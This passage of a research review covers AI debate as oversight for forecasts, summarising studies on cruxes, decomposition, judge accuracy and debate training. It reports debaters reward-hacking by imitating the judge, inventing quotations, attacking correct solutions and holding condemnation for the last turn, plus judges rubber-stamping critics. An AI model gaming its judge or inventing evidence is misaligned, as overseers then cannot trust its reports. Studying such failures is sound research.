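An honest debater may still leave out the questions that matter most to its forecast. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can name those questions in advance. They define a crux as a sub-question on which separate forecasts of the same event disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion.

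They used 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59 games from an American college basketball tournament. A model forecast each Metaculus event about 30 times, running new web searches each time. For each game, it made nine forecasts using scouting reports prepared beforehand, with three reports on each team. A model also listed the cruxes it expected, without seeing any of the forecasts. For basketball, it could read all the scouting reports first, but for Metaculus it saw only the question.

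The researchers found the real cruxes by having a model compare the forecasts two at a time and record the factual questions on which they differed. They drew 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those that had the same meaning, and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both lists. Then they shuffled the "expected" and "real" labels and counted again.

| Source | Groups with cruxes from both lists | The same after shuffling | Cases below their own shuffled result |
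|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 of 15 |
| Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 |

The cruxes the models predicted matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would. The shuffle shows how often they would match if both lists came from the same pool of questions, so the lower result means that the models predicted a different kind of question, not that they would have done better by naming questions at random.

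For the question of whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the model predicted that the forecasts would depend on whether Frontier had enough cash. The real cruxes included more specific ones, such as the bankruptcy of a rival, Spirit Airlines. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model's proposed crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, the gap in basketball shrank from 24.7 percentage points to 16.4.

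Reber and colleagues used mostly small models, so stronger ones may do better. They also counted every crux equally, and the models may have mostly missed questions that would barely have moved the forecast. By contrast, CruxBench measures importance by how far a proposed crux's answer moves a prediction market. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because using a second list of expected cruxes for the Metaculus events changed it by about ten points. The matches still stayed below the shuffled result.

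If the finding holds for debaters, asking a debater to lay out a tree before it argues is risky, because the tree may contain sensible questions but omit the ones on which the debater's own forecasts vary. The judge could then approve every leaf without examining the source of the uncertainty. Reading one finished forecast helps somewhat, but in basketball it recovered only 28.6% of the other cruxes, compared with 37.8% after shuffling.

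A better procedure would be to have the debater forecast the event many times, compare the forecasts, and build the tree from their disagreements. On average, any five of the nine basketball forecasts revealed 61% of the distinct cruxes that all nine did. But this comparison can't reveal a belief that every copy of the debater shares. If all of Alice's copies are too optimistic about building ARC, construction will not be among her cruxes, and an opponent will have to add it.

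### Making two trees agree

Soares's remedy would have the debaters draw one chain for each outcome, including one that asks what has to go right for humanity to survive. His illustration has three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival comes to 22.5%. Soares argues that listing the ways a chain for catastrophe could fail doesn't help, because the list automatically produces a high chance of survival, just as the chain automatically produced a low chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith's reversed version gives 95% for avoiding catastrophe, though he meant it to counter the effects of negative wording. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a similar complaint, that a tree about avoiding catastrophe leads people to lower estimates of the risk than a tree about reaching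 lasting safety.

For fusion, the remedy is to compare the chain for success with a chain for failure. The chain for ARC gives success a 12% chance. Failure requires ARC, Type One Energy, Helion and everyone else to miss the date. If a cautious forecaster gives each of these four conditions 80%, failure has a 41% chance. The chances of success and failure must add up to 100%, but these add up to 53%, so the debaters have to account for the other 47 points. They might notice that the first chain leaves out the other companies, and that ARC's chance of failure should be 88% to match it. If they also agree on 95% for each of the other three conditions, failure comes to 75% and success to 25%.

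The second chain also needs checking. Carlsmith replied to Soares that the survival argument depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three conditions, since people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. So the debaters would have to add a leaf to each chain for the chance that the outcome happens even if one of the steps fails.

Averaging several trees would be simpler for the judge and would limit the damage one strange tree can do, but it rewards exaggeration. The average of Bob's 11% and Alice's 40% is about 25%. If Alice expects the judge to average, she can list thirty companies at 5% each instead of ten, which raises her total to 79% and the average to 45%. Bob will then want a longer chain. Averaging also keeps any error the trees share, and trees drawn by copies of one model will probably share several.

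Reconciling the trees seems better, because a debater who adds twenty companies has to explain why the two totals no longer fit. But it takes longer, the judge has to follow two arguments instead of one, and the debaters may still disagree at the end. Carlsmith says the superforecasters' written arguments did not move him much, but he could see that their figures dropped sharply below his at the fourth premise. A debate between them should probably begin there.

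## Whether decomposition makes forecasts more accurate

Splitting a question into parts does not reliably improve forecasts, so a judge has reason to worry about how each debater chose to split it. Psychologists began testing the method in the 1970s by asking people to estimate large quantities, and researchers have since tested it with AI forecasters. It greatly improved people's estimates when they had almost no idea of the answer, but often made them worse when they already had a fair idea. It has usually improved AI forecasts a little, though some ways of splitting a question have made them worse.

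### Guessing large numbers

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 students up to five questions, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The rest answered smaller questions, including how many people lived in the country, what share of families owned cameras and how many packs a Polaroid owner used in a year, and the researchers combined the answers. They measured error as a ratio, so an answer of half or double the true figure has an error of 2.

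Three groups of students gave 13 comparisons. The students given smaller questions did significantly better in nine and worse in one. The gain was largest on the quantities people knew least about. When asked how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of the students who answered directly were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those given smaller questions. When asked how many families lived in the United States, which most people can guess fairly well, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

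In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) looked more closely at when decomposition fails. They expected it to help with quantities that are both very large and very uncertain, and collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people to test this. The table shows the typical error ratio for seven of their ten problems.

| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
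| Car accidents in the US in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

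In MacGregor and Armstrong's study, decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities but made them worse for three of the four small ones. The worst case was Argentine immigration. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so the method replaced one poor guess with several and multiplied them. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the parts have to be easier to estimate than the whole, and that their errors should not all be in the same direction.

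They also report a misprint in the 1975 paper. One question had asked how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools sent to a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the paper gave it as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it. Dividing it by the metropolitan area's population of about five million would have exposed the mistake, because the result is more than 13,000 cards per person. This suggests that breaking a number into parts can help people check it even if they did not produce it.

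None of these questions was a forecast, and decomposition is unlikely to improve probability estimates this much. People were wrong about car accidents by a factor of 93 because they had little feeling for numbers in the millions. Someone forecasting fusion power before 2040 will probably start between 5% and 50%, which leaves much less room for improvement. Very small probabilities are the closest equivalent to numbers in the millions. MacGregor and Armstrong mention the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, which is about 1 in 100 million. Decomposition might therefore help more with forecasts of rare disasters than with forecasts like the fusion one.

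If decomposition helps only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, it should help more with the construction step of the fusion chain, which has past cases to count, than with the finance step, which has none.

In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, most participants worked from breakdowns that the researchers had prepared. Eleven students who broke down two of the problems themselves did worse on both than 11 students who received a ready-made breakdown, though the groups were too small to rule out chance.

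### An hour of training

Evidence from real forecasts comes from tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a research team Tetlock helped lead, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a course in probabilistic reasoning. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained volunteers. That would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.188 and 0.178.

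The course taught people to start from base rates, update on new evidence, average independent estimates and avoid common biases. Chang and colleagues leave the question of which lessons helped to future work. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the lessons help when taught together, but it provides little evidence about splitting a forecast into conditional steps.

### Sub-questions for AI forecasters

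Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, tested sub-questions on 500 of their 1,499 questions about late 2025. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions that seemed likely to be informative. GPT-5 researched these and forecast the answers. Gemini 3 Pro then read everything and forecast the original question. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.132, compared with 0.141 when it had only the research on the original question.

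To see how much of this might be luck, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples at random from the 500 questions. The forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the samples. The improvement is therefore likely to be real, but decomposition may not have caused it, because the forecasts with sub-questions also drew on extra research, most of it done two days later. Two days can matter when every question resolves within about three months. The same amount of extra research on the original question might also have helped just as much.

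Somewhat surprisingly, sub-questions made Gemini's probabilities match the actual frequencies more closely but made it no better at separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The Brier score combines these two qualities, called calibration and refinement. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement, where higher is better, also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. If a statistical adjustment had removed all the calibration error from both sets of forecasts, the original ones would have had a Brier score of 0.115 and those with sub-questions a worse score of 0.124. These components are rough estimates from 500 questions, so the order could easily be wrong. But developers who only want better calibration may have simpler ways to get it.

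This method would also be a problem for a debate judge because Gemini had no rule for combining the answers to the sub-questions. It read them and chose a number, so nobody could recalculate the forecast after correcting an answer.

Instructions alone have improved accuracy less. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to four models with 38 different prompts. One prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the others added an instruction. A second study tested longer prompts on six models. The table shows how some of the additions changed the Brier score, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

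| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Estimate how often the event would occur in similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Split the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Make a Fermi estimate | +0.008 |
| Give the odds if certain related statements were true | +0.023 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only the last two instructions differed reliably from the plain prompt, and both made the forecasts worse. The first two did reliably better than the plain prompt, but only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and between models. Combining the more promising instructions in the second study did not reliably improve forecasts.

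The failed prompt about related statements, which superforecasters wrote, resembles a search for cruxes. It has the model list two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely, give new odds assuming each is true, and then settle on a final figure. But it does not call for the probability of each statement or the odds if the statement is false, and a model needs both to average over the two cases as Molly recommends. After generating several striking developments, a model may also give them too much weight.

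These 2024 models received little beyond the question and the instruction. Their Brier scores were around 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A model with so little information may have nothing useful to add when it breaks a question into parts.

### A base probability and separate adjustments

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, give AI forecasters a stricter procedure. The model first calculates a base probability, p₀, from a suitable statistical model if there is one. It then lists considerations that the base probability leaves out, and gives each a multiplier, LR, above 1 if it favours "yes" and below 1 if it favours "no". The multipliers apply to the odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

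odds = p₀/(1 − p₀) × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

The final probability is odds/(1 + odds). Suppose the base probability of a fusion plant is 20%, so the odds are 0.25. If successful magnet tests and a new round of investment each warrant a multiplier of 1.5, the odds rise to 0.56 and the probability to 36%. But if the investors paid because the magnets had passed their tests, using both multipliers counts the same news twice, and a single multiplier would give 27%. The model is therefore instructed to merge or drop considerations that share a cause.

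Cao and colleagues tested decomposition on 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. They compared it with an agent that used the same model, GPT-5.4, but searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose. Two sets of questions came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, so the researchers could also score the market's probability at the time of each forecast. Another set, FutureX, contains questions from several sources.

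| Source of questions | Brier score, evidence weighed in prose | Brier score, base and adjustments | Brier score, market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| FutureX | 0.127 | 0.092 | – |

These gains do not seem to come from extra research. On a subset of 90 questions, the structured agent made substantially fewer searches than the other agent at medium and high reasoning effort, and still forecast better. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence for decomposition than the FutureSearch experiment.

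The gains depend heavily on the subject, though. The score improved from 0.160 to 0.126 on Polymarket's cryptocurrency questions, but only from 0.254 to 0.252 on its sports questions. Most of the skill seems to come from standard financial formulas for how far a price is likely to move in a given time. On 369 questions about whether a price or other value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the adjustments improved that only to 0.094. There is no comparable formula for predicting when the first fusion plant will open.

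Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. The full version scored 0.076. When the model weighed the same considerations in prose, it scored 0.082, and it scored the same without the check for shared causes. The full version did best, as expected, but this test used only 37 questions, too few to distinguish scores so close together.

Because the forecaster writes down every adjustment, the researchers could review them after the outcomes were known. A second AI model compared the adjustments for share-price questions with what had happened, and judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. Adjustments were much more often too large than too small. The forecaster had also missed about a quarter of the important considerations it could have found. In April 2026 a ceasefire involving Iran was driving the stock market up. The forecaster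 often mentioned the ceasefire in its search notes but included it as an adjustment in only about half of its forecasts.

The forecaster had no motive to hide the ceasefire, so even an honest forecast can leave out something important.

### Trees of arguments for and against

Other researchers have built trees from arguments instead of probabilities. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a program in which an AI model writes arguments for and against a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". It can then write arguments for and against each of those arguments. The model gives every argument a starting score between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule uses these scores to calculate a score for the claim, working up from the bottom of the tree.

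Suppose the claim's score starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument at 0.8 and one opposing argument at 0.6. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's score moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.6. Now suppose a good objection in a second layer lowers the supporting argument's score to 0.4. The opposing argument is then stronger by 0.2, and the claim's score ends at 0.4 instead of 0.6.

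A judge could inspect this sort of structure. A user who thinks an argument deserves a lower score can change the score and see how that affects the claim, or add an argument the model missed. The program stops at two layers to avoid overloading people. Dejl and colleagues did not test whether any of this makes forecasts more accurate.

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, did test accuracy by having six models build such trees for 2,923 claims from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus, then counting how often the result was right. When every claim started at 0.5 and the models had no news articles to read, adding a second layer of arguments lowered accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations of model and site and raised it in two, by one percentage point each. The largest drop was from 78%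 to 63%. Gorur and colleagues suspect that the models filled the second layer with irrelevant arguments.

News articles helped more than extra layers, at least on the Metaculus questions, where one model improved from 68% to 81%. Merging the trees of two or three models sometimes beat each model alone, especially when the models were given articles from different newspapers. But the models were small and are now old, and the main results don't show how the same models did when they answered the question directly. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were true. On the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, always answering "no" would have been right about 71% of the time.

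A debater could exploit the scoring rule by restating one weak argument in several ways. To combine the arguments supporting a claim, the rule subtracts each argument's strength from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts that product from 1. Four arguments at 0.3 each therefore count as much as one at 0.76. Gorur and colleagues merge arguments that are similar in meaning, which would catch some repetition, but a clever debater would change more than the wording to avoid this.

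*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) describes a related procedure for groups. The group starts from a base rate, and someone proposes a new forecast. The others argue that it should be higher or lower and vote on each other's arguments. The system blocks any forecast that contradicts its author's own votes. A trial with a prototype suggested that this procedure could improve accuracy. The check would catch people whose forecasts don't follow from their stated opinions, but a debater who wanted a false forecast to win could vote to match it.

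### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI forecasters have improved a great deal since most of these experiments. Metaculus regularly compares the best AI systems with professional forecasters, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

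The prompt study and the argument trees used much weaker forecasters than these, so their results may not carry over. A strong model might look for a base rate and divide the question without being told to. Some of Cao and colleagues' results fit this idea. When they lowered GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, the agent that weighed evidence in prose became much less accurate, while the structured agent lost relatively little accuracy. On Polymarket questions, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini with the structured procedure was also more accurate than the full GPT-5.4 without it. Structure may partly substitute for reasoning, in which case better models would gain less from it. However, GPT-5.4 still gained from the structure at the highest reasoning effort they tested.

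The tie means that an ordinary human judge in a debate will probably forecast worse than either debater. The judge cannot rely on a better overall sense of the answer, so it matters more that the parts be easier to assess than the whole. But a tie on questions that resolve within months does not show that the debaters can forecast 2040 well.

### Honest forecasters and dishonest debaters

All of these experiments test whether decomposition helps forecasters who are aiming for accuracy. A debate judge also needs to know whether it helps when a debater is trying to win, where it could help more than it does in these experiments, or less.

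Decomposition could improve honest forecasts and still help a dishonest debater. Suppose Alice adopts Cao and colleagues' procedure with a sound base probability of 20%. She adds five considerations, all favourable to fusion, and gives each an odds multiplier of 1.2 when the correct multiplier is 1. Each adjustment looks modest, but together they raise the forecast to 38%. In the original procedure, the forecaster checks whether two considerations share a cause. Alice would have no reason to do this carefully, so Bob would have to do it.

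Decomposition could help the judge without making anyone's forecast more accurate. If Alice already knows that 8 of 20 power stations opened on time, listing the stations and their opening dates teaches her nothing. But the list lets Bob point to a wrong date, which he could not do if she had stated only her final forecast. Equal Brier scores with and without decomposition would therefore not show that it is useless in a debate.

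A rule that requires trees could also make honest debaters' forecasts worse. The prompt about related statements made forecasts less accurate even though the models had no reason to deceive anyone, and a similar format in a debate might do the same to two honest debaters. Whether the rule is still worthwhile depends on how many dishonest forecasts it exposes.

Researchers could measure this with resolved questions that the models have not read about. One debater would defend its real forecast, and the other would defend a figure 20 or 30 points away. Some judges would see the debaters' trees, and others would see the same evidence in ordinary prose. If the trees help, the judges who see them should have better Brier scores. The dishonest debater would have to be free to draw its own tree, whereas the people who divided up the questions in the 1975 experiment had no reason to prefer one answer.

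## How well judges check sub-claims in debate experiments

Nobody seems to have compared trees with prose in this way, but researchers have tested judges in many debates on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. These experiments help show whether a judge checks a disputed claim or just picks the debater who sounds more convincing.

### Judges that verify and judges that summarise

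In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges programming problems and visual logic puzzles that stronger models had tried to solve. In their form of debate, a proposer presents a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree and explains why. The judge then rules the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so it could in principle check everything itself. Every problem had a known answer.

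The table shows how much higher the judge scored with debate than with consultancy, on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in the reviewed transcripts where its verdict was correct.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate | Judge verified, consultancy | Judge verified, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
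| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, whereas in the first three it was clearly better. The judge also checked the critic's claims only in the first three pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more. The gpt-oss judge checked much less when there was a critic. It tended to report that the critic disagreed without testing whether the critic was right.

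In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal are less confident that the successful judges were verifying. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make mistakes on harder problems. But the researchers think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", even though it was instructed to check the solution for itself. According to the transcripts, this same judge verified 98% of the time, so a judge may write out a derivation and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

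In the three successful pairs, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own, so the scores do not rule out that the judge simply copied the critic. Copying works well when the critic is usually right and has no reason to lie, as in this experiment, where critics chose their own side. One reader objected that the setup was more like a grader with some help than an adversarial debate. In a real debate over a forecast, the critic would gain by attacking a sound sub-claim if the judge took the critic's word for it.

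The judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when it saw only the solution and the first critique as when it saw the full debate, so further rebuttals made almost no difference. But the rules did not make the debaters narrow their dispute to one claim, so the result is weak evidence about whether narrowing helps.

Weak judges may also do better when the two AI advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers worked through their disagreement step by step, and the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with a debate, while two stronger judges did about 3% worse. In a forecast, though, two advisers that share a bias could agree without ever raising it.

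### People who start with the wrong answer

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 American judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who were sceptical about matters such as vaccines and masks. Each judge decided whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then questioned either two AI debaters on opposite sides or a single AI adviser, and answered again. Experts had already established the correct answers from journal articles. The AI systems quoted sources, including some misinformation, but the judges had no access to the sources themselves.

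Debate improved the judges' Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, whereas hearing one adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the judges were slightly worse than that before the debates and slightly better afterward. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate, but they were still overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

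The single adviser is a weak baseline for debate, because the researchers assigned it the wrong side half the time. Only 49% of judges who started with the right answer kept it after an adviser argued for the wrong one. An adviser free to choose its side would presumably mislead people less often. The researchers also chose the 51 debate judges from the original 68 partly because they had engaged thoughtfully in the earlier sessions with one adviser. These judges started with about the same Brier score as the full group, so they probably knew no more about the claims, but they may have been better at following an argument.

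In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges on debates about little-known technologies. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again with only the transcript to help. One pair was about whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the subjects checked them.

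| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All these changes except Claude Sonnet 4's were statistically significant. People who heard a single adviser did not improve. The human judges started below 50% partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them had a false belief about the general topic. The AI judges in the table did not have this disadvantage, and their training had probably covered many of the facts. They therefore had less to gain from a debate, and it could still lead them to abandon a correct answer.

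Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. If so, an AI judge of forecasts may benefit more than these AI judges did, because many of the sub-claims it checks depend on news from after its training.

Combining human judges' separate votes also helped. Weighted by confidence, the combined votes were 46% accurate before the debate and 65% accurate afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement. Among copies of one AI model, discussion was slightly harmful, and copies in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. For a disputed sub-claim, collecting several independent verdicts therefore seems better than having judges decide together. Even 65% or 70% accuracy is far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted from judges in the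 physics debates.

### What debaters learn from a judge

The debaters in all these experiments were ordinary models that had not been trained to persuade the judge. Training could change the results, because debaters can learn which arguments fool a particular judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the rewards, and reward hacking means earning those rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model acted as judge and gave eight verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge saw the problem, the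 solution and the critique, but not the correct answer, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

When Alice was trained without Bob, her accuracy rose at first and then fell, while her rewards kept rising. She had learned to add comments that imitated the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. When Bob took part, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers. The steadiness matters more than the extra two points because developers without correct answers, as for questions about 2040, would not know when to stop training.

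Bob learned to please the judge as well. In early trials, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because attacks earned rewards. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

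The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Against this judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, though she also started writing in capital letters and making accusations. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than Elasky and colleagues found they did in ordinary debates, at least when the judge is weak.

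Knowing the right answer did not make Bob good at persuading the judge of it. In a separate test, he learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded him for that. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. An honest debater who knows that a forecast is wrong could also struggle to convince the judge.

In a shorter post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. The developers plan to keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they can tolerate some false accusations from Bob if her answers improve. This would suit a developer who wants a model that forecasts well, but not a grid operator who has to decide from one debate about fusion whether Bob's objection is true.

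In a smaller experiment from July 2026, the judge got worse while the solver improved. A 30-billion-parameter model solved easier mathematics problems and criticised the solutions before an 8-billion-parameter judge, which again saw the solution but not the known answer. The solver became more accurate than when it trained against the same judge without a critic, but less accurate than when it trained on the correct answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the training methods gave similar results. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

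In both experiments, larger models learned something useful from debate, unlike the small models in the prover-estimator game. But the debaters learned it from problems with exact answers, which a judge could in principle have worked out.

### Both sides expect to win

Some debate rules rely on the probabilities that debaters state, so it matters whether arguing makes debaters overconfident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten AI models hold 60 debates on policy motions. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. The researchers could check for overconfidence even though policy motions have no correct answer to look up, because only one side can win each debate. Two well-calibrated debaters who have read the same arguments should therefore give chances that add up to about 100%.

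On average, the models gave themselves a 73% chance of winning before seeing the opponent's case and an 83% chance by the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance. Models that debated copies of themselves, and knew the opponent was equally capable, went from 64% to 75%. When the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%, the average started at 50% but rose to 57%. Telling models the base rate seems to correct their starting estimate without fully preventing the later rise.

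These are older models, and confidence in winning is different from confidence in a claim, since a debater could expect to win with an argument it considers weak. If arguing a side also inflates the probabilities debaters give to claims, it would add the kind of shared error that grows quickly along a chain of claims. The judge could ask each debater for its probabilities before assigning sides, and be suspicious of any later increase that new evidence doesn't explain.

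### Experiments with forecasts

A search of research preprints, but not of forums or news sites, found no experiment in which AI systems debated an unresolved forecast before a judge. Measuring the judge's accuracy would require waiting for the outcome. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) has a similar difficulty with subjective questions, because the researchers could measure which arguments persuaded the judge but not whether the judge was right.

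In the closest experiments, AI forecasters read each other's reasoning, but there was no judge and there were no opposing sides. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 Metaculus questions that had resolved after the models' training ended. Three models forecast each question, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. When the three models were different and had the same information, their average logarithmic score improved by 0.020, or about 4%. Three copies of one model did not improve, and if anything did slightly worse. This is discouraging for debates between copies, because they may gain little from reading each other's reasoning about a forecast.

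Giving the forecasters different evidence may help. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents that read the same documents tended to converge on the same mistake. The researchers then gave every agent the most relevant documents, divided the rest among them, and had them exchange cited arguments instead of probabilities. On two sets of resolved questions, this improved the Brier score by 13% and 18% over the best alternative. The second result is the better test, because the researchers had tuned a final adjustment on the first set. Debaters could also divide up documents this way, so that Bob might know something Alice doesn't.

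Other researchers have simulated debates within a single model. Schoenegger and colleagues included a prompt that asked the model to write a three-turn debate before forecasting. Reber and colleagues had a model script a debate between a high forecaster and a low one to find the cruxes of their disagreement. The second method could help a judge decide what to look up, but no judge ruled on them.

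### From known answers to conditional steps

The results on judge accuracy should apply best to sub-claims about present facts, which already have answers. Rahman and colleagues' judges did not have the sources, so a judge that can open them should do better. But a judge that trusts the critic might not open them. A simple safeguard would be to require the judge to quote the passage that settles the sub-claim before giving a verdict.

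Counting cases for a base rate is like checking a program or a calculation, and developers could test their judges on lists of cases with planted mistakes. Choosing the reference class is harder and more like judging a debate on a policy motion.

Conditional steps have no answer yet, so it is difficult to test whether the critic is better than the judge, which is the condition Elasky and colleagues identified. Developers could compare critic and judge on past cases, such as whether investors funded other energy technologies after a successful demonstration. For this to work, the AI systems must not know the outcomes, and their skill must carry over to fusion.

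The judge also has less to verify. Checking the facts each debater cites should catch invented quotations, but the judge still has to decide how much those facts matter. This leaves it in much the same position as the weakened judge in the Google DeepMind experiment, which could not work out the answer and was easily swayed. Training on such disputes could produce the polished but unreliable forecasts that Arun describes.

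Judges in these experiments only had to rule answers right or wrong, not choose between two probabilities such as 0.40 and 0.35, and human judges were still often mistaken. If a judge has a 70% chance of ruling correctly on each of the five fusion steps, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of five correct rulings is 17%. A debate that narrows to one step needs only one correct ruling, but the judge would still get it wrong 30% of the time.
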